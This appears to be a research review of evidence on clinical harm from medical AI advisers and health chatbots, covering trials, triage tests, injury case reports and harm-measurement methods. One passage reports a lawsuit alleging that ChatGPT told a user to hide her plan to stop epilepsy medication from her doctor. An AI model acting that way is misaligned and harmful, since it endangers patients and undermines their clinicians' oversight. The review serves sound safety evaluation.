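Some of the best evidence from real care comes from AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health uses in clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers there, who have a three-year diploma, diagnose and treat patients on their own. One of them, Njeri, heard an unusual sound in an infant's heart and credits AI Consult with helping her catch it (Michigan Public, 2026). A specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri said that on any other day she would have missed the problem and the child would have gone home.

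AI Consult sends the officer's notes, without details that identify the patient, to OpenAI's GPT-4o and displays advice on diagnosis and treatment. The officer decides what to prescribe and whether to refer the patient, so a score based on tool access would rate AI Consult as little more than a privacy risk. According to *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, the officer had to click a button in the first version and choose one of four kinds of feedback. The second version checks the notes automatically and shows a green, yellow or red signal, with red for critical concerns.

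In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from 2024 in which officers used the first version of the system. The physicians found potentially harmful advice in 115 visits (7.8%), most often an inappropriate drug. Some mistakes came from a poor fit with local conditions. For example, the AI sometimes treated a blood oxygen level of 95% as abnormal, although that is normal at Nairobi's altitude.

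Officers fully or partly adopted the harmful advice in 67 of the 115 visits (58%). By the researchers' count, they followed only 22% of the advice that could have made care safer. The good advice still affected more visits, reducing a risk in 118. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the AI's advice.

Ordinary inertia, rather than a preference for bad advice, may account for much of the gap between 58% and 22%. Agweyu and colleagues later audited the visits with major safety concerns. Many turned out to be matters of judgement, and in most of them the AI had left something out or endorsed a mistake already in the officer's notes. An officer could "adopt" that kind of advice by doing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually meant changing the plan. In 62% of all visits, officers changed nothing in response to the AI. Still, the AI missed an opportunity each time it approved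 a mistake it should have questioned.

The second version looked better in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), which covered 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Officers with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Reviewers found these errors in the records. Fewer errors should mean better care, but the study couldn't establish that patients recovered faster or more often.

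*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial that randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the second version and enrolled 9,691 of their patients. The trial counted a treatment as a failure if, within 14 days, the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

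Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the plausible range was from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate, a large effect to expect from advice when 98% of patients already do well, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

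The trial found better diagnoses and treatment plans in the officers' notes. But officers could copy the AI's suggestions into their notes, so some of the improvement may be in what they wrote rather than in the care they gave. The trial found no clear change in how often officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or started treatment for high blood pressure.

Physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the AI's outputs that came with a red alert. They rated 918 as safe and appropriate or mostly so, and 42 as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The reviewers thought that 716 of these decisions were unjustified. In at least 521 of those, the officer had rejected some or all of the advice, since only 195 decisions followed it fully. Because only 42 outputs were rated unsafe or inappropriate, ignoring good advice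 must have been a much more common mistake than following bad advice.

The trial can't rule out rare but serious harm. There were 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers didn't attribute any of them to AI Consult. But if wrong advice led to one extra death in every 10,000 visits, a trial with fewer than 5,000 patients using the tool would probably not have included such a death. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in events this rare could require more than 100,000 patients.

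## How can an agent that only advises harm a patient who uses it directly?

An agent that talks to patients can harm them by giving wrong advice that no clinician sees before the patient acts on it. The patient chooses what to report, often without knowing which symptoms matter, and may not recognise a wrong answer. If the chest-pain adviser told a caller directly that the pain could wait until tomorrow, the caller might go to bed, even though the agent had used no tools.

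Many healthcare skills on ClawHub are for patients and other consumers. Most of the research is on chatbots rather than agents with tools, but a chatbot that discusses someone's symptoms over several messages does much the same job as the chest-pain adviser.

### Why people do worse than the chatbot alone

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of whether chatbots help people assess symptoms. The researchers assigned 1,298 UK adults to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Participants read invented scenarios, named the conditions they had considered and chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance.

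When the researchers gave them the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

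Some of the loss came from what people told the models. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out important information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) describes two users with the same scenario of a life-threatening condition. The chatbot advised one user, who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had", to go to the emergency room. It advised the other, who didn't use those words, to stay at home.

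Accuracy fell even more when people used the models' answers. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but people included one in their final answers only about half as often. Of the conditions the models suggested, 34% were correct, compared with 39% of those people listed, so people chose barely better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random.

Bean and colleagues collected these data between August and October 2024, and current models are much more capable. A better model might ask about the missing symptoms and commit to one clear recommendation. But the participants left out details even with a complete written description of the illness in front of them, and someone who is frightened and in pain could find it harder to give a full account.

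### False reassurance in an emergency

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its chatbot feature for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as test results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to getting care, and whether the patient passed on misleading comments, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. ChatGPT Health gave 960 responses and had to choose one of four levels of urgency in each.

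ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to the emergency department, in 33 of its 64 responses to clear emergencies (52%). Researchers call such advice *under-triage*. ChatGPT Health also recommended seeing a doctor in 65% of its responses to cases that patients could have managed at home, but it never sent these patients to the emergency department.

The 52% failure rate comes from 64 responses about just two conditions, worsening asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. In a separate test on stroke, meningitis, a severe allergic reaction and a tear in the body's main artery, ChatGPT Health recommended emergency care in all 128 responses. The results are therefore strong evidence of a problem with one asthma scenario, but they don't show how often ChatGPT Health misses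 emergencies in general.

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower called the study "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios" (Healthcare Brew, 2026). According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, OpenAI said the tool is for ongoing conversations in which users can add context and ask follow-up questions. The test allowed only one message and one reply.

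In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) examined how much the format matters by giving the same four emergency cases (two versions of each condition) to six other models, without the misleading comments or obstacles to care. They couldn't test ChatGPT Health because it wasn't available in their region.

| Format of the case and answer | Under-triage in the four emergency cases |
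|---|---|
| Original wording, answer by choosing a letter | 17% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer by choosing a letter | 21% |
| Rewritten as a patient's message, answer in free text | 50% |

These results support OpenAI's complaint that the format affects the score, but not the idea that a more natural format makes the advice safer, because free-text answers did worst here. But in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, using an asthma case they had written, three models recommended emergency care in every response when they could answer freely and in at most 24% of responses when they had to choose a letter.

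The 50% figure also overstates the danger. Every free-text answer that counted as under-triage advised care on the same day, which the scale grouped with waiting 24 to 48 hours. For a person with worsening asthma, seeing a doctor that afternoon is much safer than waiting two days, although it could still be too late. Many answers also recommended emergency care only if the patient had a particular warning sign. That advice may be sensible if the patient checks for the sign, but none of these tests continued the conversation to see whether the patient would.

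More recent models still make this mistake, though perhaps less often. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports a test on questions about breathing problems. Of the 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5's advice wasn't urgent enough in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash's in 8 and Grok 4.1's in 11. The cases differ from those in the ChatGPT Health test, so the lower rates don't prove that the models have improved.

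### Patients who already have the wrong idea

A patient who has already settled on an explanation may describe the illness in a way that supports it. In the ChatGPT Health test, for cases where two levels of urgency were both reasonable, the advice shifted in 13.3% of responses when family or friends had made a misleading comment, compared with 3.3% when they had not. Most of the shifted advice was still medically acceptable.

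In *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations*, Zuo, Wan and Wang (2026) studied the effect of a much more stubborn patient. They used a language model to play patients in 1,273 cases from medical exam questions. In one version, the simulated patient described the case neutrally. In the other, the patient believed a wrong answer, emphasised the facts that fitted it and played down the rest. After three rounds of conversation, the model being tested chose from four answers.

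All six models did worse with the biased patients. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 82% to 74%, while GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 64% to 25%, no better than guessing. Zuo and colleagues also report that more than a third of each model's errors matched the patient's mistaken belief, but each question had three wrong answers, so a third of the errors would match by chance. The fall in accuracy is stronger evidence, because the medical facts were the same in both versions.

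Telling the models to watch for bias helped little. Accuracy rose by about 10 to 39 percentage points for most models when a separate reasoning model, o1-mini, read the conversation and made the final diagnosis. Current chatbots that reason before they answer may therefore be harder to mislead than the older models in this study. Real patients may also be easier to correct than simulated patients told to keep their mistaken belief.

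### Google's personal health agent

A more complex agent can still do harm mainly through the text it writes. *The anatomy of a personal health agent* (Heydari, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a research system from Google that combines three specialised agents. One analyses data from devices such as Fitbits, another interprets the data alongside blood tests and medical knowledge, and the third coaches the user. A coordinating program assigns work to the agents and combines their answers.

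Five clinicians reviewed health summaries that the medical agent had written from the data of 30 people. They judged 83% to have little or no potential for harm, 15% to have potential for mild harm and 2% for moderate to severe harm. So 17% raised a safety concern, although nobody was injured. These percentages probably count the clinicians' individual ratings, because 2% of 30 summaries is less than one summary. They apply only to the medical agent's summaries, not to the full system's other output.

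The same clinicians rated 65% of the medical agent's summaries as useful or very useful, compared with 30% of those from the ordinary Gemini model the agent was built on. A summary can be both useful and risky, for example if it explains nine results well and wrongly dismisses the tenth.

Ordinary users may struggle to notice such problems. When Heydari and colleagues compared the full system with two simpler ones, health experts rated it 17% higher on average, but users rated it only 5% higher. Users might reasonably value different things, such as a friendly tone. But people who can't tell a good answer from a mediocre one are unlikely to catch a subtle mistake about a blood test.

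This system could get a high technical risk score because its data agent writes and runs its own code, which the rubric by Ling and colleagues would rate as critical. But removing that ability wouldn't stop the medical agent from misinterpreting a blood test.

### Conversations about suicide

*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI estimate that about 1.2 million people a week indicate a suicide plan or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. A chatbot can fail these people by missing a warning sign, discouraging them from seeking help or not giving them details of a crisis service.

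In the ChatGPT Health test, a banner linking to a US crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 written cases involving suicidal thoughts. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 responses when the message described only symptoms and in none when the message also included normal test results. Those results shouldn't have affected the banner, because normal blood tests don't make a suicidal person safe. ChatGPT Health still advised that patient to see a professional within 24 to 48 hours, which the doctors considered acceptable.

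Bentley and colleagues studied whether software can reliably detect unsafe responses. They checked an automated test, VERA-MH, on 90 simulated conversations between chatbots and language models playing users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians rated each conversation on five points, including whether the chatbot recognised the risk and directed the user to human help. The clinicians agreed with each other at 0.77, where 1 is perfect, and an AI judge agreed with their consensus at 0.81.

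This suggests that the AI judge can apply the scoring rules about as consistently as clinicians can. However, the clinicians gave mixed ratings of how realistic the simulated users seemed, and all of them worked for Spring Health, a mental health company that also employs some of the researchers. A chatbot with a good score has avoided responses that experts consider dangerous. The study didn't follow any real users, so it can't show whether a better score means fewer suicides or injuries.

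### Documented injuries

*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide, which he bought online. Three months later he went to hospital, convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His blood bromide level was 1,700 mg per litre, compared with a normal maximum of 7.3. He developed hallucinations and tried to escape. He spent three weeks in hospital and recovered.

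The man bought and ate the bromide himself, so the injury didn't depend on ChatGPT having access to any outside system. A single case like this can show that an injury is possible and how it might happen, but not how often such injuries happen or whether chatbots cause more of them than websites or books do.

It isn't certain how much ChatGPT contributed to this case. The doctors never saw the conversation, and the man had designed the experiment himself, partly inspired by having studied nutrition. The doctors note that what he read about swapping chloride for bromide probably referred to other uses, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning. In *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*, Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026 and found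 that none repeated the mistake, though he was more concerned about what their answers left out.

Some recent lawsuits allege worse harm. The Hebrew article *אל תספרי לרופא* (גואטה, 2026) reports that the parents of a 31-year-old Seattle software engineer say she died after following a ChatGPT plan to stop taking her epilepsy drug. They allege that the chatbot told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue it even when she had seizures. OpenAI responded that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention. Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) covers a lawsuit by a Florida pastor who says that ChatGPT's advice kept him from getting care and led to a serious health crisis. These are allegations, not court findings, but the lawsuits may reveal the full conversations, which the doctors in the bromide case never had.

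### Do disclaimers change what people do?

Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT* reports that an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the bromide case by pointing to the company's service terms, which state that its services are not for diagnosing or treating any health condition. OpenAI made a similar statement when it launched ChatGPT Health, but it has also described the tool as able to recommend how urgently users should follow up with a clinician. A person with chest pain could easily take such a recommendation as medical advice despite these disclaimers.

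People can ignore a warning even when it appears during the conversation, where it should be harder to miss than in the terms. *LLM-supported self-diagnosis and self-treatment of familial Mediterranean fever* (Pauz, Kremer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 34-year-old man who had suffered attacks of fever and severe pain since early childhood. Almost three decades of investigations hadn't produced a diagnosis that explained them. In June 2025 he discussed his symptoms with the chatbot DeepSeek, which helped narrow the possibilities to an inherited inflammatory disease.

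DeepSeek repeatedly recommended that the patient see a specialist, but it also gave him specific information about genetic testing and the drug colchicine. He arranged the test himself, bought colchicine in Egypt and started taking it without seeing a specialist first. His attacks stopped, but his liver enzymes rose, which can be a sign of liver damage.

In this case, the recommendation to see a specialist didn't stop the man from treating himself. It may have been unlikely to, because the same conversation gave him the information he needed to do so. After so many years without an answer, he also had good reason to doubt that another appointment would help. Other users might well follow the same recommendation, but one case can't show how many would. Researchers could find out by randomly varying the recommendation and recording what people do next.

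Most of the healthcare skills on ClawHub have no disclaimer or statement of scope. Adding one would be easy, but there is little reason to assume that it would make them much safer. Heydari and colleagues treat the disclaimers in their system as only an initial safeguard. They recommend that future versions detect high-risk questions and either refuse them or direct the user to a clinician, and that researchers test these measures for false reassurance and unnecessary alarm.

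### The alternative to asking a chatbot

Many people who ask a chatbot about their symptoms don't have a doctor available. Robert Wachter, a doctor at the University of California, San Francisco, told Riddle that the chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than advice from a second cousin. He encourages patients to use these tools, but not to replace a doctor. Adam Rodman, a hospital doctor who researches AI at Harvard, discourages people from using them to judge emergencies but recommends them for preparing for an appointment or understanding one afterwards.

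Chatbots have also prompted people to get urgent care. *Overcoming Normalcy Bias in Acute Myocardial Infarction* describes a man in his early sixties who had chest discomfort, a cold sweat and pain in his lower teeth. He thought he was tired or had a dental problem, and his pulse and blood pressure readings at home didn't alarm him. He was having a heart attack, but he sought emergency care only after describing his symptoms to a chatbot. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence as a First Responder in Adolescent Testicular Torsion*, a chatbot told an adolescent with a twisted testicle to seek emergency care. Doctors have about six hours to restore the blood supply, and many boys wait too long because they are embarrassed.

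Like the bromide case, these cases have limits. They show that chatbots can help, but not how often. A fair comparison must also include the alternatives' mistakes. In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended the emergency department for all five written emergencies. The online symptom checker of NHS 111, the English health service's advice line, did so for four and recommended a call with a nurse for the other, an eye emergency. Five cases are far too few to rank the tools, but they show that an official service can make the same kind of mistake.

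The randomised study by Bean and colleagues is the best evidence on whether chatbots help people more than a web search does. People with a chatbot were no better at deciding what to do than the comparison group, who could look things up, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Newer models might change that result. The study also can't show whether a chatbot is better than no information at all, because the comparison group had other sources.

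### The missing evidence on injuries

Nobody knows how many patients chatbot advice injures. Most studies measure whether an answer is unsafe, and Bean and colleagues measured what people would choose in an invented situation. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review, found that people said they would be less likely to follow a chatbot's advice than a physician's, but the studies it covered rarely observed whether people followed the advice or sought care. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* (Baydili, Tasci and colleagues, 2026) found very little evidence connecting false health information from AI to lasting changes in behaviour or to clinical harm.

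The rate of unsafe answers doesn't by itself show how many patients are harmed. Suppose a chatbot tells 100 people with worsening asthma to see a doctor in the next day or two. Some will ignore the advice and go to hospital, and others will recover at home. Some would have stayed at home anyway, so the chatbot may not have changed their outcome. The advice harms those who would otherwise have gone to hospital in time and who get worse because they waited, and no study described here counted them.

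## How can clinical harm be measured directly?

An agent's wrong answer injures a patient only if somebody acts on it and the action, or the resulting delay, does damage. A hospital can estimate the number of injuries by measuring each of these steps and multiplying:

expected harms = uses × P(serious error) × P(adopted given error) × P(harm given adoption)

Here *P* means probability, and a serious error is one that could injure a patient if somebody acted on it. P(adopted given error) is the adoption rate, and P(harm given adoption) is the chance of injury once somebody has acted on the error. The formula counts a rash and a death as one harm each, so the hospital has to weigh severity separately.

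### A worked example

Suppose one agent only gives advice, while another acts without review, for example by placing drug orders. All the inputs here are invented:

| | Adviser | Agent acting without review |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Serious errors | 5%, or 500 | 0.5%, or 50 |
| Errors adopted | 50%, or 250 | 100%, or 50 |
| Adopted errors that cause harm | 10%, or 25 | 10%, or 5 |

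The adviser causes 25 injuries and the acting agent causes 5, so a risk score based on tool access would wrongly rank the acting agent as riskier. But this result depends on the acting agent making a tenth as many errors as the adviser. If the acting agent's error rate were 2.5%, it would also cause 25 injuries, and at 5% it would cause 50.

Tool access mainly changes the adoption term. If the hospital let the adviser carry out its own recommendations, nobody could reject a wrong one, so adoption would rise from 50% to 100% and injuries would double. In a clinic where nurses caught most of the adviser's mistakes and acted on only 5%, the same change would cause twenty times as many injuries.

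Tool access can affect the other terms too. An agent that can read the chart might make fewer errors because it knows about the patient's allergies. An agent that changes records overnight might cause more harm per error because nobody notices the mistake until morning.

The last term has to be measured on errors that people adopt, because these may differ from the rest. Suppose half of the adviser's 500 errors are glaring. People adopt 10% of these, and the adopted ones cause harm 18% of the time. The other half are subtle, so people adopt 90% of them, but the adopted ones cause harm only 2% of the time. Multiplying the average adoption rate (50%) and the average harm rate (10%) across all 500 errors again gives 25 injuries. The correct total is 9, with 4.5 from each half. Experts who rate the danger of every error could therefore overestimate harm if people tend to catch the worst ones.

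The uncertainties in the adviser's three probabilities also multiply. If each probability could be half or double its estimate, the expected number of injuries could range from about 3 to 200.

A hospital also needs to know how many patients would be injured without the adviser. Some of the 25 patients might have been injured anyway because the nurse would have made the same mistake alone, and the adviser may prevent other injuries. Suppose nurses' mistakes would injure 60 patients over 10,000 calls without the adviser. With it, bad advice contributes to 25 injuries and nurses' other mistakes cause 20, for a total of 45. The adviser therefore prevents 15 injuries on balance.

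### How ISO 14971 treats the same steps

Makers of medical devices already use a similar method. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and the severity of that harm. The manufacturer identifies each hazard, meaning a possible source of harm, and works out how it could lead to a hazardous situation, in which a person is exposed to it. The manufacturer can then split the probability of harm into two parts:

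probability of harm = P1 × P2

P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and P2 is the probability that it leads to harm. For the chest-pain adviser, the hazard is wrong advice, and the hazardous situation is a caller with a heart attack who stays at home because the nurse accepted it. P1 therefore combines the error and adoption terms, and P2 is the chance of harm given adoption. With the invented numbers above, P1 is 2.5% per use and P2 is 10%, so the probability of harm is 0.25% per use.

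The manufacturer then rates the severity of the harm, often on a scale from negligible to fatal, and compares the combination with its own criteria for acceptable risk, which the standard doesn't set. If the risk is too high, the manufacturer should first try a safer design, then add protective measures, and rely on warnings last. Removing an agent's power to place orders is a design change, having a doctor call back every chest-pain patient is a protective measure, and a disclaimer is a warning. After release, the manufacturer has to collect information on what happens in use and revise its estimates.

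The method depends on probabilities that are hard to obtain for a language model. IMDRF suggests assuming that the software will fail, which avoids estimating the error rate, but the probabilities of adoption and harm must still be estimated. *Leveraging simulation to provide a practical framework for assessing the novel scope* (Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues, 2025) proposes using computer simulation to estimate the steps from hazard to harm, within the risk analysis that regulators already use. The simulation is meant to narrow the uncertainty and identify where real-world evidence is needed.

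Most tests of medical AI weren't designed to measure clinical harm. *MATRIX* (2025), which describes a system for testing medical chatbots on simulated patients, argues that existing evaluations mainly check clinical accuracy. It also argues that they fit poorly with ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, because they lack a structured list of safety failures and do little to detect what goes wrong during a conversation.

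Several methods can fill in parts of the formula:

| Method | What it can measure | Does the agent's output affect patients? |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-rated benchmark | Serious errors and their potential severity | No |
| Simulated patients | Errors that arise during a conversation | No |
| Silent trial | Errors on real cases | No |
| Chart review | Errors, adoption and some injuries | Yes |
| Incident reports | Injuries and near misses that somebody noticed | Yes |
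| Randomised trial | Net effect on patients | Yes |

### NOHARM: rating the harm in each recommendation

The most detailed measurement of serious errors is *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark since expanded with models from 2026. Its 100 cases, ten in each of ten specialties, are drawn from 4,356 real questions that doctors at Stanford had sent to specialists electronically, with incidental details changed to protect patients' privacy. Each case also has ten variants with details that shouldn't affect the advice, for a total of 1,100 tasks.

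For each case, the researchers had eight language models suggest good and bad actions a doctor might plausibly take, such as ordering a test, starting a drug or sending the patient to the emergency department. Merging duplicates left 4,249 actions across all cases. Three physicians rated every action, giving 12,747 ratings. A doctor should recommend actions rated 7 to 9, so leaving one out is an error of omission. Recommending an action rated 1 to 3 is an error of commission. Actions rated 4 to 6 are uncertain, so neither recommending them nor leaving them out counts as harmful.

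The most serious errors are omitting an action rated 9 and recommending one rated 1, either of which could cause severe harm. An error was classified as severe only if all three physicians agreed; otherwise it was given a lower severity level.

In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of the drug nivolumab and wants to continue treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and referring her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro advised going ahead with a slower infusion and drugs to reduce the reaction.

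Wu and colleagues tested 20 language models and four clinical AI tools, and found potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The four clinical tools, which search medical articles or guidelines before answering, did best. A hypothetical doctor who did nothing was also scored, with potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. Even the worst model did better than that, although a patient's real alternative is usually a doctor's own plan or a wait for the specialist.

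The large share of omissions matters for agents that only advise, because a hospital can use permissions to block a dangerous order but not to add a missing test to a list of recommendations. Some omissions may be less alarming than the figure suggests, though. A language model graded the answers strictly, often counting an action as missing if the answer only implied it. Many omissions also concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might arrange without being told.

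The grader seems fairly reliable. On 1,410 ratings of individual actions, its agreement with three physicians was 0.80, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.78 among the physicians themselves. But the grader only had to decide whether an answer included each action on the list. Physicians had already made the harder judgement of how harmful each action or omission would be. Their ratings fell within a three-point range for 95.5% of the appropriate and inappropriate actions, but most of these physicians work at academic hospitals, and doctors elsewhere might rate some actions differently.

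The cases came from outpatient questions that could wait for a written reply, so they provide little evidence about emergencies such as chest pain. The benchmark is also too small to detect rare failures, and could easily miss an error that kills one patient in a thousand. A model's answers to variants of the same case have a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85, so by a standard statistical adjustment, the 1,100 tasks provide about as much information as 120 to 180 unrelated cases.

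Keeping severity separate also helps because the overall score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24, so three moderate errors count as much as one severe error. Wu and colleagues chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, and didn't derive them from how patients or doctors would weigh one kind of harm against another.

### How physicians used the advice

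Wu and colleagues also ran a randomised trial with 101 US physicians in general practice, internal medicine and emergency medicine. Each physician wrote plans for six of the cases, two with ordinary references, two with access to GPT-5.4, and two with any resource they liked, including AI. The researchers scored the resulting 606 plans in the same way as the models' answers.

Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI, but still lower than many AI systems alone. Only 72 of them messaged the provided assistant, averaging 1.8 messages per case. The assistant often suggested appropriate actions that the physician left out. If the physicians had added all its suggestions to their own plans, the combined plans would have scored higher than both their actual plans and the assistant's advice.

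Physicians who chose to use AI did much better than those who didn't, but that comparison wasn't randomised. Keener or more skilled physicians may have used AI more, or physicians may have used it for particular kinds of case. The randomised comparison, which is more trustworthy, showed a modest gain.

The trial adds evidence on how often doctors ignore good advice, which affects the number of injuries an adviser prevents. It doesn't show how often they follow wrong advice, which earlier experiments measured by planting errors or reviewing real visits. It also can't measure the last term, because no patient received any of the plans.

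Having a second AI check the first one's advice might reduce the errors that reach a doctor. Wu and colleagues also tested this and found that it worked best when the final reviewer was a strong model. Combining models from different companies helped more than having a model review its own answer, probably because different models make different mistakes. A hospital could use this to lower an AI adviser's error rate without changing its permissions.

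### Do hallucination rates track clinical danger?

Many evaluations report how often a model hallucinates, meaning it states something no source supports. Allaf and Ozcan (2026), in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*, tested whether this rate reflects clinical danger. They asked five language models 100 questions about orthodontics, 45 of which included something that doesn't exist, such as an invented bracket system or treatment protocol.

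Of the 500 answers, 449 (89.8%) contained at least one hallucination, but only 65 (13.0%) contained an error that the researchers thought could change a patient's treatment. Most of the other answers with hallucinations had untraceable references. Dentists can't check advice against a made-up reference, but a made-up protocol could lead them to give the wrong treatment. A hospital that used the 89.8% rate as the chance of a serious error would overestimate that chance about sevenfold.

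| Model | Answers with any hallucination | Answers with a potentially clinical error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95% | 15% |
| GPT-4o | 96% | 13% |
| Llama 3.3 | 100% | 16% |

Hallucination rates and clinical error rates put the models in almost the same order, with only DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o changing places, although Allaf and Ozcan conclude that the two measures rank the models differently. The gap between the best and worst models is 27 percentage points for hallucinations and 6 for clinical errors. It doesn't shrink in relative terms, though, because Llama 3.3 made 1.6 times as many clinical errors as Claude Opus 4.5 but gave only 1.4 times as many answers with hallucinations. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two models differed significantly in clinical errors. The study is therefore good evidence that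 hallucination rates exaggerate how often an answer is dangerous, but weak evidence that choosing a model by its hallucination rate leads to the wrong choice.

The 13% figure depends heavily on what counts as clinical. Allaf and Ozcan treated an invented device as a waste of a dentist's time, but a dentist who chose it over a real one could harm the patient. Counting invented devices raises the figure to 24.8%, and their broadest definition raises it to 43.6%. No outside clinician rated the answers.

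The setting was also unusually difficult. Sixty of the 65 potentially clinical errors came from the questions with invented details, partly because a made-up protocol could count as such an error only in those questions. In the other questions, 5 of 275 answers had a potentially clinical error. A dentist asking ordinary questions might see a rate much closer to that.

None of the study's categories covers omissions, which is a more basic gap. An answer that failed to mention a necessary X-ray would count as free of hallucinations. If omissions make up most of the severe errors in orthodontic advice, as they did in NOHARM, an audit of false statements would miss much of the danger.

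### Using AI models as a jury

Physicians' ratings are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried to replace them. In *No-Harm-Jury*, Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa (2026) had the language model Ministral-14B answer 3,000 medical questions from three existing benchmarks. Five models, including Ministral-14B itself, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 on seven kinds of harm, including false information, psychological harm, unnecessary cost and loss of privacy. The system takes the median of the five scores for each kind and labels an answer "Critical" if any median reaches 0.4.

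After excluding empty answers, the jury produced 99,715 scores for 2,849 answers, far more than a panel of doctors could realistically provide. It labelled as Critical 13.4% of answers about clinical cases, 9.0% of answers to Indian medical entrance exam questions, and 2.9% of answers about research abstracts. False or incomplete information was the most common reason in all three sets.

Nobody knows how well these labels match physicians' judgement, because the study had no physician ratings to compare them with. Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa acknowledge this, and say that one of their examples of a Critical answer may be a false alarm. The jurors' instructions may have caused other false alarms, because they defined scores up to 0.5 as only minor concerns, but an answer was labelled Critical at 0.4.

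The jurors also disagreed a lot. The correlation between two jurors' scores ranged from 0.23 to 0.53, and the strictest model's average score was about twice that of the most lenient, Ministral-14B, which was scoring its own answers. Taking the median limits the effect of one outlying score, but it doesn't help if most jurors miss the same problem. For example, a dangerous answer may pass if three of the five miss a drug interaction.

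NOHARM's grader compared answers with physicians' ratings, and the researchers tested how well it did so, whereas No-Harm-Jury's models had to judge the harm themselves. A hospital that wants to automate its checks could use such a jury to choose which answers a doctor should read first, but it would also need doctors to check a random sample of the answers that passed.

### Simulated patients

A benchmark question usually contains all the facts, while a real patient may mention them late or describe them vaguely. Researchers can test how an AI system handles this by having a language model play the patient. In *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Health Care AI*, Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues (2026) ran 500 conversations between simulated patients with depression and an AI system that recommends antidepressants. They based the patients' medical histories on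 data from US health records and varied how the patients spoke and behaved.

The system had to match each thing a patient said to a standard medical term. Its first choice was right 81.9% of the time for patients who spoke like people with a good understanding of health information, 69.6% for those with a moderate understanding and 47.6% for those with a limited one. A phrase such as "my morning pill for my nerves" gives the system much less information than the drug's name and dose. The accuracy of the recommendations also fell, from 0.73 to 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

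An average error rate can hide a much higher rate in one group. Shawon and colleagues point out that limited health literacy is more common among people with severe depression, so the system may work worst for these patients, who need it most. Such errors may also go unnoticed for weeks, because a doctor usually needs 6 to 12 weeks to tell whether an antidepressant is working.

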